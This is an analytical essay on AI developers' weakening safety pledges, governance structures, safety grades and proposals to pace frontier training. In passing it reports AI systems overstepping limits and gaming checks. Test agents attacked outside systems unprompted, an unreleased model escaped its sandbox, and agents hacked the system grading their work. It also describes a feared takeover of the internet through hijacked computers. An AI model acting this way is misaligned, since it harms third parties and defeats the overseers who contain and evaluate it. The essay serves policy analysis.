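Anthropic said in 2023 that its trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and it has kept that promise. The October 2026 filing sets no end date for the trust's power, though it can be amended. The founders' voting majority on most other matters comes from a single share held by a company they own, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). They lose that majority only if fewer than three of them remain in the company for 90 days.

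Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and can do so without losing any voting power. This weakens their personal financial motive for speed while leaving them in charge. Their control also means that outside shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to abandon a delay, nor could anyone easily force the founders to begin one unless the trust's directors chose to confront them.

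### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders negotiated a stronger protection than either of these when they sold the company to Google in 2014: an ethics board that was supposed to control any AGI they built. The board met at SpaceX's headquarters in 2015 and seems not to have met again. The founders then spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a council made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Google has never published the original agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it broke the terms or the terms were not binding.

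Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has followed much the same course as Anthropic's policy. In the first version, from May 2024, the company said it would pause development or deployment, or take other protective steps, if a model reached a warning threshold before the right safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers did something similar. The same month, Google withdrew its public promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI.

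The framework has also grown to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that it "remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment" without the agreement of Google DeepMind's executives. The founders had tried to settle that question twelve years earlier.

### Models withheld and delayed

Developers have sometimes held back models at real cost to themselves, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it in March 2023. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and could write working attacks for as little as $50 each. A company that cared only about sales might have released Mythos immediately, although the first serious attack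 using it would also have been a commercial disaster.

The American government imposed or requested some of the later restrictions. The Commerce Department suspended a safeguarded successor to Mythos days after Anthropic released it in June. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the government had asked it to. These cases show that governments can delay a release, but they are not evidence of what the companies would do on their own.

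The most recent voluntary delay is Anthropic's. In November 2026 it put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would affect customers sooner than a delay in training.

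Reassigning that many researchers is expensive and hard to fake. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement, so investors either expected the delay to cost little or thought a more careful company was worth more. The second explanation would support Amodei's claim that responsible behaviour can be profitable. The delay also falls outside the company's formal commitments. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current, so its leaders can end the delay whenever they choose.

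Anthropic gave up money to defend its usage rules, but they prohibit less than many people would assume. Early in 2026, it rejected the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) points out that the rules still allow AI to help choose targets. When journalists asked Amodei about a reported link between Claude and a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran, he said he did not know how the system had been used. He added that the use would not have broken the company's rules, because a human made the final decision.

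In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds to Amodei's claim to have given up revenue for the mission by concluding that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes doesn't. These cases fit that conclusion. The restraint has been real, but it has lasted weeks or months, and the company has chosen when to exercise it each time.

### Independent grades

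The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed attempt by outsiders to compare the companies. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the areas they knew best against absolute standards. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six results to get an overall score. On its scale, a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0.

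| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

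The differences between companies next to each other in the ranking are often too small to mean much. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute gives it a C+ elsewhere in the same report. Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom is more informative. The three companies whose founders or leaders have talked most about catastrophe do better than the rest, so their concern has had some effect on what they do. All three still get their worst grade for existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of systems much more capable than today's.

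The index relies mostly on what companies publish about themselves, and the institute admits that it cannot check most of it. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. Because the six areas count equally, Anthropic's B+ for sharing information offsets much of its D+ for existential safety. The institute also organised the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that call. The experts award the grades independently, but the institute selected the evidence they use.

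Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause if their models come close to specified dangers, a finding that doesn't depend on anybody's grading. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, told Krishan that Anthropic and OpenAI had made their pledges conditional on what competitors do, while Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

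### Competition or second thoughts?

Learning more about the risks could explain some of the changes developers made to their pledges, such as Anthropic's decision to stop treating an early sign of autonomy as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. But if learning were the main cause, some companies should have concluded that they needed a firmer promise to stop, and none of these four did. Since 2023, Anthropic has expanded its firm commitments mostly on reporting and review, and has dropped the ones that could have delayed a model.

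Competition is a more likely cause than the character of any one leader, because four companies with very different ownership and control all retreated from the same promise within about a year and a half. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, Google DeepMind is part of a listed company, Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Anthropic has its founders and its trust. Two of the four now make the promise depend on their rivals.

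The record is much less useful for judging whether developers are sincere. A company that wanted only money would drop a promise to pause once keeping it became expensive, but so would a company that sincerely believed the world would be worse off if it fell behind, which is the reason Anthropic gives. No one can observe what these companies would have done with less money at stake. Companies that promised little, such as Mistral, have broken few promises, but that hardly makes them safer.

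Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan that people inside the companies feel trapped and that only binding standards for everyone could work. What happened to OpenAI's nonprofit partly supports him, since the promise that survived was one that public officials could enforce. The table below lists the main commitments and what became of them.

| Commitment | Date | Status in December 2026 | Company's explanation |
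|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: an ethics board controls any AGI | 2014 | Apparently inactive since 2015 | Little public explanation |
| OpenAI: stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI | 2018 | Never used; absent from Altman's 2026 principles | Altman now expects only to work with other projects at times |
| OpenAI: cap investors' returns | 2019 | Cap removed in October 2025 | The cap no longer suits a field with many AGI companies |
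| Anthropic: do not push the frontier (disputed) | By 2022 | Anthropic has released frontier models since 2024 | Some employees say it was a priority and not a promise |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its 2023 computing power for superalignment | 2023 | Team disbanded in 2024, reportedly without its share | Other research groups would take over the work |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | 2023 | Conditional on competitors since February 2026 | A lone pause would let the least careful set the pace |
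| Anthropic: define the next safety level in advance | 2023 | Dropped in March 2025 | Capabilities do not arrive in neat groups |
| Anthropic: a trust elects most of the board | 2023 | Kept, though the trust's power can be amended | The board should not answer only to shareholders |
| Google DeepMind: hold back models, or take other steps, if safeguards are not ready | 2024 | Cancelled, according to Nong | Its adoption of the framework may depend on other developers |
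| Anthropic: outdo outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards | February 2026 | Met in October 2026, ahead of schedule | It built an automated system to do this |

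## Whether the developers can slow down together

Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to pause depend on what competitors do, so the promises matter most if competitors can slow down at the same time. At the start of 2026, Amodei argued that a joint slowdown was hopeless. By early December, both companies had delayed some of their own training and were proposing industry-wide limits.

### Amodei's change of mind

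In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned in January that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power, perhaps without the maturity to use it. He still called even a substantial slowing of AI untenable. His reasoning, as Puel (2026) summarises it in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, was that if democracies slowed down, autocracies would carry on without limit. Amodei wanted companies and legislators to adopt modest rules while they gathered evidence for stronger ones, because regulation can destroy economic value and often backfires. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei admitted AI might kill everyone and then warned people against asking for anything too costly.

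Amodei's position changed twice in the next eight months. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that Claude Mythos had shown the dangers were no longer hypothetical. He proposed that a regulator should test frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, and block or reverse the release of any that fail. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, he asked the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to improve its models more slowly.

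Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that in July, agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents with similar aims and greater abilities could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic and others had seen similar but milder incidents, so he thought every frontier developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

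These are reasons to want a slowdown, but they don't make one easier. Autocracies were as free to continue in September as they had been in January. The better explanation for Amodei's new view of what was possible is that his rivals had started moving towards a slowdown. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Three days before Amodei's essay, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026).

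His proposal was also more modest than what he had rejected. By "pacing," he means that companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one to align and safeguard it, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so.

### Why not in 2023?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. Amodei thinks this made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He says that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Bostrom similarly argues that safety work is most productive when researchers can work with the dangerous system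 or something close to it.

This is a fairly good answer for alignment research, though Anthropic developed Constitutional AI on models of about that generation. It is a poor answer for other work that takes time. Amodei complains in his June essay that Congress can need several years to act and that early government measures were at least a year behind the technology. A pause in 2023 would have given governments more time to prepare the inspectors and laws that he now wants quickly. He could reply, as he does in June, that nobody then knew what form the dangers would take, and that rules written too early tend to miss them. But training evaluators and securing a datacentre don't require a precise forecast.

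### Three steps, and the lead over China

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take in strict order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer lets in a team from an outside body such as METR, which checks whether the company follows its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
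2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The other two steps depend on the evaluators, because a promise to go slowly means little to a rival who cannot check it. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

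He sets one firm limit, which is that the United States must keep its lead over China. He believes that coordinated pacing could buy the time he wants without giving that lead up, but the two aims are harder to combine than he suggests. Suppose American developers are L months ahead and slow to a fraction f of their former speed, while Chinese developers keep to theirs. The lead shrinks by 1 − f months every month, so it lasts for

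L ÷ (1 − f) months.

Over that period the slowdown delays American progress by exactly L months, however gentle it is. For example, a lead of seven months, the average that Epoch AI finds, lasts 14 months at half speed and 28 months at three-quarters speed, but either way the slowdown adds seven months. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. American companies could therefore gain about a year at most by themselves, and they could not gain two years unless China slowed down as well.

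Chinese developers might slow down anyway if they had less American work to copy. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips, which would hold them back further. Any slowdown beyond that depends on the third step, over which he has the least influence. To support it, he can cite White House moves in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help the two governments manage an accident, but it would not limit either country's AI training.

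Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the limit itself. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. If he is right, Americans could use more of their lead for safety work than Amodei allows.

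### Who agreed, and to what

By the night of 12 September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly said yes to slowing down together, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also supported the idea. Jensen Huang had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier. His company, Nvidia, sells most of the industry's chips, and a slower industry would buy fewer of them. Zuckerberg also objected, and Trump rejected the idea within days.

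The others committed to very little by agreeing, because the essay did not propose that anyone act alone, apart from the evaluators. Hassabis and Musk had both already favoured a pause in principle, so they could endorse the essay without changing their minds.

Altman had gone further before the essay appeared. At an OpenAI staff meeting, he had raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, although agreement might be hard to reach, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

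David Sacks told both companies that they could slow down without waiting for the government. This was a fair challenge to anyone who presented competition as a complete excuse, and within three months each company had delayed something. His suggestion is less persuasive as a policy, because Anthropic's objection to pausing alone still applies and Sacks opposed the kind of rule that would address it.

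Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, starts from much the same doubt but reaches the opposite conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and infers that nobody should leave the remedy to a man whose company was then winning the race. In a newsletter post about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock offering. The offering went ahead in November and raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days after its shares began to trade, Anthropic announced the training delay.

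Karpf also objects to the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish the bank, but if METR publishes a worrying report about Anthropic, Anthropic can decide what to do about it.

### A lawsuit and an accord

American law treats an agreement between competitors to restrict what they sell as a serious offence, even when their motive is good. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

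Going by the public evidence, the subscribers will struggle to prove an agreement. The leaders had answered one another's essays and posts, and OpenAI had begun its pause weeks before Amodei asked for one. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to keep rivals from meeting, and an effective limit on training needs the detailed bargaining that they would advise against. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A statute that bound every developer would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

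The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is the closest developers have come to a joint commitment so far. Its four layers of control, from internal checks to a board committee, all test whether a company follows rules it wrote itself, so a developer could double its pace of development and still pass every check. Nvidia also signed, although Huang opposes slowing down, which is another sign that the Accord has little to do with pace.

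The Accord's value for pacing is indirect. If outside evaluators routinely work inside these companies, they will be able to verify a limit once there is one. But the Accord is voluntary, so any company can withdraw the evaluators' access when it becomes inconvenient.

### Finding something to limit

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) observes that nobody could enforce a speed limit on AI without a way to measure speed, and that Amodei's September essay did not specify one. In the autumn, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it is to pace the technology, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

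On 22 November, Pachocki proposed tying industry-wide limits to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text it has never seen (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A perplexity of 3 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely fragments. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, on a private collection of its own computer code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

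Loss is an appealing measure because developers can calculate it before a model has learned to do anything in particular, and because it has fallen steadily as models have improved. Under Pachocki's plan, no company would take its loss below a first limit until its methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a definite milestone. A week later, Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

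Amodei wants to control how fast models improve, whereas they want to limit how far ahead of people the models may get. One advantage of such a limit is that a company cannot get past it by moving slowly. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) found that the essay did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

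The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes two technical objections that Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, raised on 4 December. Each company measures its loss on its own code, and some code is easier to predict than other code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI is not comparable to a loss of 0.76 at Anthropic. An outside evaluator could probably solve this by testing every company's models on the same secret text.

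His other objection, that perplexity measures only pretraining, is harder to meet. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and can make it much more capable without improving its loss. Kaplan gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own index of capability. A cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Agents trained to get high scores are also the most likely to cheat to get them, and Amodei says that the agents in the July incident tried to hack the system that graded their work.

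A workable limit would therefore have to combine perplexity with tests of finished models, but Anthropic found tests of that kind too ambiguous to act on when it dropped its promise to pause. Still, Kaplan responded to OpenAI's figures by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, so two fierce competitors disclosed their numbers within two weeks. OpenAI had kept such numbers private since at least 2019.

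### Amodei's five rules

Amodei published the sequel to his essay on the same day as Altman and Brockman. Amodei proposes a law based on five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists them along with the steps that Anthropic has taken by itself:

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a frontier model starts training or internal use | Publishes risk reports under its own policy |
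| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | No equivalent among the steps announced |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve the next one | A wait of 14 days |
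| Pacing the frontier | Thresholds that stop training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up | A delay of at least six weeks in pretraining; no general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |

The power to block training is the largest change since June, when Amodei's aviation rule applied to releases. It also addresses Karpf's point, because it would give evaluators the backing of a regulator, which they have lacked. Anthropic cannot create that power voluntarily, so this gap in the table is more excusable than some of the others.

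The speed limit is the most original of the five. It is meant to stop recursive self-improvement from running away, and its effect depends on how much each new model helps. While a company waits, its researchers can go on using the previous model. If the new one would make them s times as fast, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/s) days of progress.

Suppose a new model speeds up research by a quarter. Anthropic's 14-day wait then sets its research back by less than three days, and a 90-day wait would set it back by 18. If the new model doubles the speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The rule is sensibly designed, because the delay is small when AI adds little to research and grows as AI adds more.

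The wait also sets a minimum time between generations. If every model helped to build the next one and training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations in a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. Only the longer wait would do much to contain the runaway that Good described. Anthropic's version also permits immediate use of the new model for safety and security work, and the company decides which models count as advancing the frontier. A developer that wanted to avoid the wait could release a series of improvements, each too small to count.

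Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with it. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. He also agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The new Congress may be more receptive than the old one, but Trump could still veto a law.

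### Has anything slowed down?

The two companies that had called most loudly for a slower pace both released new models in the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about ten weeks later. Anthropic announced two models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in the world and GPT-6.2 Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

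This doesn't settle much, although it looks damning. Companies begin training a model months before they release it, so a pause in August or September would mainly affect releases in 2027. Anthropic's delay moves the start of pretraining from November to January at the earliest, and customers would not expect that model for some time anyway. Its pause in general releases could be visible sooner, but it began just after Anthropic released the top-ranked model, when a company has least to lose by waiting.

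The evidence about training is better, though incomplete. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Heath had reported a pause in August. These may be one pause or two, and outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's account how much work stopped or for how long. The company was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips not being used for training can often serve customers, so the pause may have hurt the company less than it would have at another time.

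Anthropic has given more detail, and says that no incident prompted its delay. That makes the delay a better sign of policy than OpenAI's pause, since almost any company would stop to investigate an escape. The staff Anthropic is moving to safety and security include some of its most senior capability researchers. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and put its most sensitive models on restricted computers. Security matters for pacing because anyone who steals a model also gains the lead it represents. But Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and much less of the year or two that he says would make a real difference.

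So the strong version of the claim about competition is false. A leading developer can lose a few weeks and survive, and Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Nobody has tested whether one could survive losing six months, since neither company has so far given up more time than the ordinary gap between releases.

"Progress will still seem fast," Amodei wrote in September. The public would see fast progress whether pacing worked or nobody tried it, so his success is hard to judge from the models themselves. Better evidence would come from inside the companies: the date each large training run began, the computing power it used, and the share that went to safety. Embedded evaluators could publish these figures. They could also check Anthropic's 14-day wait by comparing the day a model finished training with the day it first worked on its successor. Their findings would be meaningful only if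 they had the right to publish without the company's permission.

It would also help if a company named its limit before reaching it. OpenAI has published a scale and promised a threshold, but has not set it. A threshold chosen now, while nobody knows which company it would stop first, would be much easier for rivals to accept than one chosen after a particular model had crossed it.

The most convincing test of a company's willingness to slow down is whether it does so when it is behind. Anthropic's November delay was not such a test, because the company was ahead. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company will decide in January whether to begin training or extend the delay. If OpenAI or Google has released a better model by then, Anthropic will lose far more by extending the delay than it did in the first six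 weeks.
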